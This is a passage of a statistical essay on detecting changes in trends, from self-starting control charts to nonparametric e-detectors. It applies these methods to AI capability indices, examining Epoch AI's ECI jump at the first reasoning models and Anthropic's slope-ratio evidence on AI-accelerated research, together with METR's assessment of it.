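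If users could not find the cause of an alarm, they left out the subgroup that had triggered it but kept all the shifted data before it. The baseline then absorbed the shift, so the Shewhart chart gave false alarms at 0.86% of in-control subgroups instead of 0.27%, and signalled at only 1.1% of shifted ones, compared with about 3% for known values. If users could trace each alarm to its cause and remove all the shifted data, the false-alarm rate was 0.27%. Starting with 200 subgroups lowered the rate without tracing to 0.44%.

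In 2020, Capizzi and Masarotto proposed a delay that does not rely on users finding the cause. The chart keeps its current baseline until

(sum of squared standardised deviations since the last update) < A × d − B,

where d is the number of readings since that update, and they suggested A = 1.5 and B = 50. While the process is in control and the baseline is accurate, the sum grows by about 1 per reading and the right-hand side by 1.5. The right-hand side starts 50 behind, so the first update comes after about 100 readings. A shift of one standard deviation makes the sum grow by 2 per reading, which normally blocks the update.

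Smaller shifts often enter the baseline before the chart signals. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the sum grows by 1.25 per reading, so the update comes after about 200 readings. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) point out in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* that a Shewhart chart with a nominal ARL of 500 takes 202 readings on average to detect such a shift. In their simulations with 50 baseline readings and a nominal ARL of 370, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated with shifted data before they signalled.

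They also found that updating with some shifted data can still improve a chart. A likely reason is that a small shift distorts the estimated standard deviation only slightly, while the extra readings make it much more precise. On the Shewhart chart, the best settings for every size of shift updated more readily than A = 1.5.

Delays of this length are too long for a short trend, since a hundred readings would take 25 years in a quarterly series. With a flat baseline of eight readings, the sum grows by 1.575 per reading on average even without a change, because s is sometimes much too small. That is more than the 1.5 the rule allows, so a chart that started with a low estimate might never correct it. A short fixed lag, like the two days that the EARS method C2 leaves out, would slow the absorption. But the mean used for each reading would then leave out the reading before it, so the covariances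 would not cancel and the exact limits would no longer hold.

### Guarantees without a known baseline

Rank-based charts do not assume normality. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, replace each reading with its signed rank among the readings so far, so the limits are the same for every symmetric distribution. With suitable scores, the charts detect shifts in normal data about as fast as a standard CUSUM. However, the user must specify the in-control median, which for a trend is the unknown line. Lombard and Hawkins mention other rank charts that require no parameter estimates.

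Recent work aims for guarantees for much wider classes of data. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) treats the distributions before and after the change as unknown, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α for a chosen α.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a general method. For each distribution that might describe the unchanged process, the analyst starts a new *e-process* at each reading and adds up all those started so far. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 if the candidate distribution is correct. The chart signals when the smallest total across the candidate distributions reaches a threshold A.

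If nothing has changed, one of the candidates is the true distribution. When the chart stops, the expected total for that candidate is at most the expected number of readings taken, which is the ARL. The total is at least A at that point, so the ARL is at least A, as guaranteed. The probability of a false alarm within the first m readings is also at most m/A, so a threshold of 320 keeps it at or below 5% over 16 readings, without a separate baseline period.

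For normal data with an unknown variance, their chart for the mean detects a shift of δ standard deviations after about

log A / (½ log(1 + δ²))

readings. For A = 320 and a shift of two standard deviations, that is about seven. But Saha and Ramdas prove this only for changes that come after far more than log A readings. Here log A is 5.8, so a history of eight readings does not meet the condition. They also note that an immediate change is indistinguishable from no change, because the new distribution could equally well have been the baseline all along.

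*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes a chart that does not assume even a known family of distributions. The chart ranks each new reading among all readings so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, these numbers are independent and uniform whatever the distribution, much as Hawkins's scores are independent and normal. Earlier charts of this type, by Vladimir Vovk, could take a time proportional to the square root of the ARL to detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart the evidence at every reading, which reduces this time to one proportional to the logarithm of the ARL. They prove that this is the best possible rate for late changes.

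A high ARL does not by itself prevent early false alarms, so they also give their chart the same m/A bound as Saha and Ramdas's chart.

Ranks carry little information when history is short. If the ninth reading is the highest so far, the number computed from its rank is a random value between 8/9 and 1, whether the reading exceeds the others by one standard deviation or by thirty. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that absorption occurs in charts other than Hawkins's. If the change comes at a fixed early point and monitoring continues, the readings from before the change become a negligible share of the data, and the chart adapts to the new distribution. They could establish the best possible delay only when the history before the change grows without limit.

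A trend also violates the assumption behind the ranks. Almost every new point on a rising series is the highest so far, so the chart would signal the trend itself. Recursive residuals remove the trend, but they are independent and identically distributed only if the scatter is normal. An analyst who ranked them would therefore still depend on normality, the assumption that ranks are meant to avoid.

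## Epoch's capability index and the jump of September 2024

Data from a real capability trend are less favorable than those from the artificial trend, which had eight evenly spaced points and independent scatter. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both scored far above earlier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A monitor that started with GPT-4 in March 2023 would have had five record scores for its baseline.

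### A forecast from five records

The scores below come from the table that Epoch AI published with data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
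| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | fixed |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.77 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0 to 138.0 |

A least-squares line through the first five rises by 2.3 points a year, and the residual standard deviation s is 1.24 points. The line forecasts 129.2 for 12 September. O1-preview scored 6.6 points higher, which is 5.3 residual standard deviations and almost three years of progress at the fitted pace. If the line and the scatter were known exactly, the probability of a score this high would be about one in 18 million.

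With five points and two fitted coefficients, s has only three degrees of freedom. Allowing for that alone raises the probability to 0.65%. Including the error in the projected line multiplies the standard deviation of the forecast error by 1.24, so the t value is 4.3 and the probability is 1.2%. The jump is still unusual, but a plug-in calculation would make its probability about 200,000 times too small.

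Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate its user chose:

- A plug-in limit of 3s lies at 132.9, and both models exceed it. Its false-alarm probability on that date is 4.7%, 35 times the nominal 0.135%.
- A limit with a true rate of 5% lies at 132.8, and again both exceed it.
- At a true rate of 1% the limit is 136.2. O1-mini exceeds it and o1-preview does not.
- At the factory rate of 0.135% the limit is 143.4, far above both.

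An analyst who kept the five-point line and the factory rate would have seen no alarm until April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview, when GPT-5.5 Pro became the first record to cross the limit. It comes so late because the limit widens almost as fast as later models pull away from the line.

A self-starting CUSUM does better and would have raised an alarm three months after the jump, on the usual assumptions of a straight trend and independent, normal scatter. O1-mini, the higher of the two, gives a normal score of 2.4 and raises the sum to 1.9. Adding it to the baseline more than doubles the fitted slope, to 5.1 points a year, and raises s from 1.2 to 3.2. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 with a score of 142.67, is then 9.5 points above the new line, or only 3.0 of the new standard deviations. Its normal score of 1.8 still raises the sum to 3.2, just past the threshold of 3 that keeps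 the false-alarm probability over eight new points at 5%.

### How much the verdict depends on the baseline

Those assumptions are doubtful for five record scores, and small changes in the baseline greatly change the result. The table below repeats the test for o1-preview with four baselines. The older scores come from the data table used in Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025.

| Baseline | Slope per year | o1-preview above the line | Probability of a score this high |
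|---|---|---|---|
| Five records, newer table | 2.3 | 5.3s | 1.2% |
| The same without GPT-4 | 11.5 | 37s | 0.15% |
| Five records, older table | 3.1 | 2.2s | 9% |
| Nine records from December 2021, older table | 8.3 | 0.6s | 32% |

GPT-4 largely determines the baseline's slope because it is isolated in time, while the other four baseline scores fall within four months of each other. It led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Without GPT-4, the other four scores happen to lie almost exactly on a line, with an s of 0.08 points. That is implausibly small for scores whose 90% intervals are about six points wide, and it explains how a deviation of 37 residual standard deviations can have a probability as high as 0.15%.

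The newer and older tables disagree mainly about Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The older table lists it once, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The older score probably belonged to the September version. With the May date, it became the fifth record in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly doubled s, and even the plug-in limit gave no alarm.

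Record scores are also a selected sample. The line's forecast for September was 129.2, below the 130.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached, so any new record had to lie above the line. Under the fitted trend, a model released that day had a 32% chance of beating 130.0. If it did, its chance of reaching 135.77 was 3.7%, three times the chance calculated without accounting for selection.

The scores themselves are also uncertain. The intervals for the four baseline models that have them correspond to a standard deviation of roughly two points, more than the scatter around the line. If an analyst took two points as the known scatter, the probability for o1-preview would be 0.4%. But the intervals cover uncertainty about each score, not real differences between models released at about the same time. The errors are also not independent, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, and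 a new benchmark result can shift the score of a model that has no new results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because the scale fixes its score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

These scores depend on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so nobody could have run this test with them in September 2024. Changing the scale alone would not affect the test's result, since it would stretch the gap and the scatter equally, but the joint fit also uses results that came later.

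The date was also chosen after the event, because we now know that reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The newer table lists 13 further records from that month to June 2026. If the trend never changed and an analyst tested each of them against a refitted line, there would be a 14% chance that at least one looked as surprising as o1-preview.

Later data help estimate the error in the five-point line. Epoch AI now fits one line to ten non-reasoning records, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to 13 reasoning records. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and reaches 132.6 in mid-September 2024, 3.4 points above the five-point forecast. If this line is more accurate than the five-point line, about half of o1-preview's apparent jump was error in the baseline.

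The 90% prediction interval around that line runs from about 127 to 138, and both o1 models lie inside it. Epoch AI calculates the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled sets of scores and using Student's t distribution for the scatter in each. This accounts for a short baseline better than a plug-in limit would, but the formula has no separate term for the error that scatter causes in the line's level and slope, so the interval may still be somewhat too narrow.

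The later records are therefore much stronger evidence of a change than the first jump. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as the other line.

### Searching for the date of a change

Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 by searching the whole series for the place where a bend fits best. The search models the 17 record scores as

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

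where t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ and b + c after it, and the two segments meet at τ. The program tries 5,000 candidate dates, fits a, b and c by least squares for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. That date is 8 April 2024. The second slope is 1.85 times the first, which the summary rounds to an acceleration of 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1.

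A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra coefficients. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is, apart from a constant,

AIC = n × log(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared residuals and k the number of fitted quantities. Lower is better. The straight line has k = 2 and an AIC of 48.8, and the bent one has k = 4 and an AIC of 43.6. The difference corresponds to a 42% cut in the sum of squared residuals. A second criterion with a heavier penalty, the BIC, also prefers the bend, by 47.0 to 50.4.

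If the analyst had named 8 April 2024 in advance, a conventional F test would give a probability of about 0.7% that a straight trend with independent scatter would produce such an improvement in fit. Searching for the date raises that probability, because scatter can produce an apparent bend at many different dates. The increase is far smaller than 5,000-fold, since neighbouring dates give almost the same fit.

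Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples. This tests whether the result depends on a few points. It does not estimate the false-alarm rate, because every resample comes from data that already contain the apparent bend. To estimate that rate, an analyst would have to simulate straight trends and count how often the search finds an equally good bend.

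The April date falls five months before the first reasoning models, which may be a result of how the trend was fitted. The two segments must meet, so the fit cannot represent a sudden jump and instead starts the steeper segment early enough to reach the new level. Similarly, Epoch AI's reasoning line, extended backwards, meets its non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. Progress may also have accelerated that spring, since the four records from February to June rose at 11.5 points a year, but four records are too few to be confident.

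Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison covers eight trend curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. One of the curves allows a jump. Epoch fits each curve to an early stretch of data, measures its errors on later scores, then adds one observation and repeats. For the ECI, the first stretch ends in June 2024, just before the jump. The main measure is the forecast error over the next six months.

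Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, a mathematics index and the length of task that AI systems can complete. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the comparison supports an acceleration but does not show what form it took. The fourth measure, built from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools may have made recent training methods less useful there, and adds that only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

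### Looking back and watching live

Testing each curve on later data resembles live forecasting, except that the list of curves was drawn up after those data were available. In September 2024 an analyst could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because there were only two and both had appeared on the same day. It also would not have been obvious that "reasoning" was the right way to divide the models.

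The breakpoint search had a similar advantage. It found the April 2024 date using 11 later records that an analyst working on 8 April 2024 did not have. The search also considers only dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which makes sense for a historical study but excludes the most recent changes, which a monitor is meant to catch.

Historical studies and monitors also differ in the errors that matter. A historical study searches one finished series once, and its false-alarm rate is the chance of finding a convincing bend in a straight trend. An analyst can use a breakpoint search as a monitor by repeating it with every new model, but it then needs a higher threshold because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the economists' repeated 5% tests.

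### How soon a doubling would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind paper that introduced the method behind the ECI. They generated capabilities that rise along a straight line and then accelerate, turned them into benchmark scores, and estimated the capabilities again from those scores alone. They then fitted two segments to the frontier models, estimated the breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a threshold, which was 2 for a doubling.

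Their example series starts in 2020 and covers 600 models over ten years, with each model tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. The acceleration comes at the start of 2027, which gives a baseline of seven years. By a rough calculation, about one model in five would set a record on these settings, giving about 80 records before the acceleration, compared with five in the September 2024 baseline.

The scatter of individual models has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so 0.05 corresponds to about 1.2 ECI points. This is close to the scatter around the five-point line, but much less than the 4.2 points around a line through the nine records from December 2021. (The formula as printed adds the scatter only to models before the break. If the program did the same, it made detection too easy.)

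With this scatter and all models accelerating, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when they raised the scatter from half to four times the baseline level.

They also ran simulations without any acceleration, and the rule raised a false alarm in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the scatter and the length of the observation period. A long baseline did not prevent this, because it improves only the estimate of the slope before the break. If the estimated breakpoint falls near the end of the series, the slope after it is estimated from only a few records. With one record a month and the example's scatter, two records after a known breakpoint would suggest a doubling about 10% of the time by chance, and the search can choose among many breakpoints.

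The rule is a plug-in limit on the slope ratio, comparing the estimate with 2 however uncertain the estimate is. A threshold of 2 is also an odd choice for detecting a doubling, since an accurate estimate will be below 2 about half the time. The rule detects accelerations quickly partly because the ratio fluctuates so much. That may explain why, to the surprise of Ho and colleagues, the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, and an eightfold acceleration took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one.

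If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the rule always detects a doubling, then with a false-alarm rate of 38% an alarm raises that probability to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call the rule ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing might reduce the false alarms. In a post summarising the paper, Epoch AI says the simulations "reliably" detect a doubling within two to three months, but leaves out the false-alarm rate.

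The same rule raised no alarm on the real scores up to November 2025. It found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. When Ho and colleagues added sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would have detected the acceleration in the first data set but not in the extended one, and would have raised the false-alarm rate above 38%.

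## Anthropic's slope ratio for its own models

Anthropic applies a slope ratio much like Ho and colleagues' to its own Claude models. It introduced the measure on 7 April 2026 in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, where the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

The result matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research well enough to compress two years of progress into one. Crossing it requires a lasting doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI. The slope ratio can help show whether the pace has doubled, but not whether AI caused it.

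### How Anthropic builds the score and the ratio

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, is the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Like the original, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

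1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. A program fits all the values together, which works even if most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. In April 2026 the fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

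Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its capability score less certain. When a model scores 95% on a benchmark, an error of one percentage point changes its implied capability about five times as much as it would at 50%.

To measure the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best configuration and leaves out every model that did not beat the company's previous record. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a separate line to the records on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this three times, with breakpoints at the three models before Mythos Preview.

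With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the later slopes. The later segment contains three records when it starts at Opus 4.5 and two when it starts at Opus 4.6.

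Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart, on 5 February and 7 April. Because the interval is so short, a one-point error in either score changes the annual slope by six points. The date matters almost as much as the score. If Opus 4.6 lay on the earlier trend and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, the ratio would be about 3.6. If Mythos Preview had been announced a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been 2.4.

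### One model above an eight-point line

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, gave a more useful comparison. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above.

The slope is lower than the 15.7 in the earlier card, probably because Anthropic corrected a scaling error. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, points out that Anthropic had assigned the fixed score of 130 to the second model named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI assigns it to the first. The mistake stretched the scale but would not have affected the slope ratio.

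A baseline of eight models is as long as the artificial trend, so if the models are equally spaced, the corrected limits for the trend's ninth point also apply here. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 2.46 residual standard deviations above the line, and 5.8 points exceeds it only if the residual standard deviation is below about 2.4 points. At the factory rate of 0.135%, the limit is 6.2 standard deviations above the line, and the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.9 points. Mythos Preview came somewhat less than a quarter after Opus 4.6, but this changes the limits by only about 2%.

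| Residual scatter | Probability of a gap of 5.8 points or more, plug-in | Probability, corrected for estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 in a billion | 0.19% |
| 2 points | 0.19% | 3.1% |
| 3 points | 2.7% | 8.9% |

Both April cards show the scores only on a chart, so outsiders have to judge the scatter by eye or from indirect evidence, some of which suggests it is small. When abstatisticalconsulting read the scores off the chart and compared them with the nonprofit METR's measurements of the length of task each model can complete, the AECI explained more than 99% of the variance in the logarithm of task length. For eight models spaced 3.4 points apart, 1% of the variance corresponds to an error of about 0.8 points, so the older scores probably contain little measurement error.

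But scatter around a trend in time also includes real differences between models, which may vary in size or in how long they waited for release. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 appeared nine days apart, and their scores relative to the trend line differed by 4.8 points. If they were two random draws from the same trend, that gap would imply a scatter of 3.4 points, above the 2.4 points at which Mythos Preview stops being unusual. A single pair is weak evidence, and these two models are not of the same kind. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size and notes that it probably also waited longer before its evaluation.

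Opus 4.7 has no direct effect on the ratio because it did not beat Mythos Preview's record. If an analyst counted both models, they would average 3.4 points above the line, which passes the 5% limit only if the scatter is below about 1.7. Leaving out models that fall short of the record makes sense for measuring how fast the frontier moves. But it keeps a very high score in the trend and excludes the lower scores that follow, so the ratio is slow to recover from a lucky result.

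### How noisy the ratio is

The ratio also has sampling error. Suppose new records arrive once a quarter, the true slope stays at 13.6 points a year, or 3.4 a quarter, and each score scatters around the trend with a standard deviation σ. An early slope b₁ estimated from eight models then has a variance of σ²/42. The late slope b₂ has a variance of 2σ² if it is estimated from two models, or σ²/2 if it is estimated from three.

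The ratio is 2 or more when b₂ − 2b₁ is zero or positive. On an unchanged trend that difference has a mean of −3.4. If the two slopes are independent, its variance is

σ²(1/Sxx + 4/42).

For σ = 2 and two late points, the standard deviation is 2.9. Zero is then 1.17 standard deviations above the mean, so an unchanged trend gives a ratio of at least 2 about 12% of the time.

| Records in the late segment | Scatter of 1 point | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 3 points |
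|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | less than 0.01% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 5 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 0.5% |

The number of late records matters more here than the length of the baseline. Even if the early slope were known exactly, the 12% probability would fall only to 11%. A third late record would reduce it to about 1%, because the late segment would be twice as long.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were actually 61 days apart, less than a quarter, which raises the 12% to 21% with a scatter of 2 points. An unchanged trend would produce a ratio as high as 4.3 only about 0.6% of the time with a scatter of 2 points, and 5% of the time with a scatter of 3. Anthropic's higher figure is therefore reasonable evidence of a departure from the trend, but it is a very poor measure of the departure's size, because its standard error is at least 1.2 with a scatter of 2 points.

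These probabilities also assume that the analyst chose the breakpoint and the test before seeing the data. Anthropic introduced the ratio in the same document as the model whose score stood out, and reported it for three breakpoints. The three ratios share most of their data, so testing all of them raises the chance of a false alarm by less than a factor of three. Anthropic gave the full range instead of only the largest figure, and used the ratio as one piece of evidence in a broader judgement, with no fixed threshold for action.

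### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing whole families of benchmarks and after removing groups of models, and says this confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable. Elsewhere in the card, it says that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both statements may be true if the slope rose in every calculation but by different amounts.

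It also refitted the whole index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at that time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good test for a monitor because it comes close to measuring the false-alarm rate directly, but the number of models is again small. If fitting a line requires at least three models, an analyst can test only the last five of the eight. Even if none of those five looked like a break, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

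The error bars on the chart come from 100 refits, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They are probably too narrow. If an average over n benchmarks has a variance of s²/n, leaving out a random fifth changes it with a variance of only

(s²/n) × (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = s²/(4n),

so the spread of the refits is about half the standard error. The bars show how much a score depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic regards as its greatest uncertainty. Like Epoch AI's intervals, they leave out the scatter of models around the trend, which extra benchmarks would not reduce.

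### What caused the rise

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but argued that AI was not the main cause. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview, who said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can't check this because the details are confidential, though it gave some external reviewers more information.

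A model's score reflects how much earlier models helped in building it, so any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview itself could appear only in its successors' scores. Even if the bend were due entirely to AI, it would have come from older models.

Anthropic's staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company argued that research progress rises much less than productivity, because promising ideas still need large experiments and computing power is limited. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

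Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a factor of about 1.75 from the same fourfold uplift. That implies a power of 0.40, so an uplift of only 5.6 would be enough to double the pace. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about how close Anthropic was to its threshold, and neither is based on much data. The uplift figure came from an opt-in poll with 130 responses and a fixed set of answers. In a review of an earlier risk report, published in May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

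Anthropic also followed up on several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person specified. The company notes that it checked only positive claims, which could bias this result.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its experience that the model did not come close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and none of these arguments determined the conclusion. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it.

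### Later models

Either a one-off jump or a lasting change in slope could have produced the ratio seen in April. If a larger model had raised the level once by 5.8 points and progress had then continued at its old pace, the ratio would have been about 2.7 with one quarterly record after the break. It would then have fallen to 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 as three more records were added. A lasting increase in slope would have kept the ratio high.

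For several months, public releases added little to the trend. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in a system card in June, did advance it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, that model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5.

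The next estimates were lower than most of the April range. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speedup at at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card and at about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model.

METR researchers then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

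This ratio is much stronger evidence of a bend than the April ratio, because the late segment covered a year. The segment also included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With five quarterly records after the break and a scatter of 2 points, an unchanged trend would give a ratio of 1.9 or more about once in 5,000 cases. Choosing among several possible breakpoints would raise that probability, but not by enough to make chance a likely explanation.

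The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimate also varies with the choice of method, and thezvi gives an overall range of about 1.3 to 3. Even that wider range excludes 1, which would mean an unchanged pace, but both it and the confidence interval include values well below 2.

A single jump could still explain part of the result. For scores spread evenly over a year, a permanent jump of J points halfway through adds 1.5J to the fitted annual slope. A jump of 5.8 points would raise the slope from 13.6 to 22.3, a ratio of 1.6, even if scores rose at the same pace before and after it.

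Total progress over the year depends less on when a jump occurred. METR found that Anthropic had gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the past year's gain would be 13.6 points above that rate, and a jump of 5.8 points would account for less than half of the excess. Thezvi thinks a single step at Mythos Preview could explain the public releases, but not the unreleased models as well. The case for a lasting increase in slope therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

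### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR reached a different conclusion about the cause than Anthropic had in April. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, whose share was growing. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different models. Human researchers may have produced the advances behind Mythos Preview, while Mythos Preview and its successors sped up the work that followed.

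Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A 12-fold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 with the exponent implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate, and 2.7 with the one implied by Greenblatt's. METR's measured ratio is between these two factors, though it averages over a year in which most models were less capable than the latest one. The 12-fold figure still has the weaknesses of self-reported productivity.

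If AI caused most of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, its contribution alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one, so AI may not have doubled it. But a twelve-month average understates the current pace if progress was still speeding up at the end of that period.

People who have studied the evidence therefore disagree about the threshold. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR agreed in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

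Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because these estimates are so uncertain, 1.97 and 2.03 are indistinguishable, and a rule that treats them differently depends on noise.

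Outsiders can check the measurement of the bend better than the explanation for it. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff did not fully agree. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.
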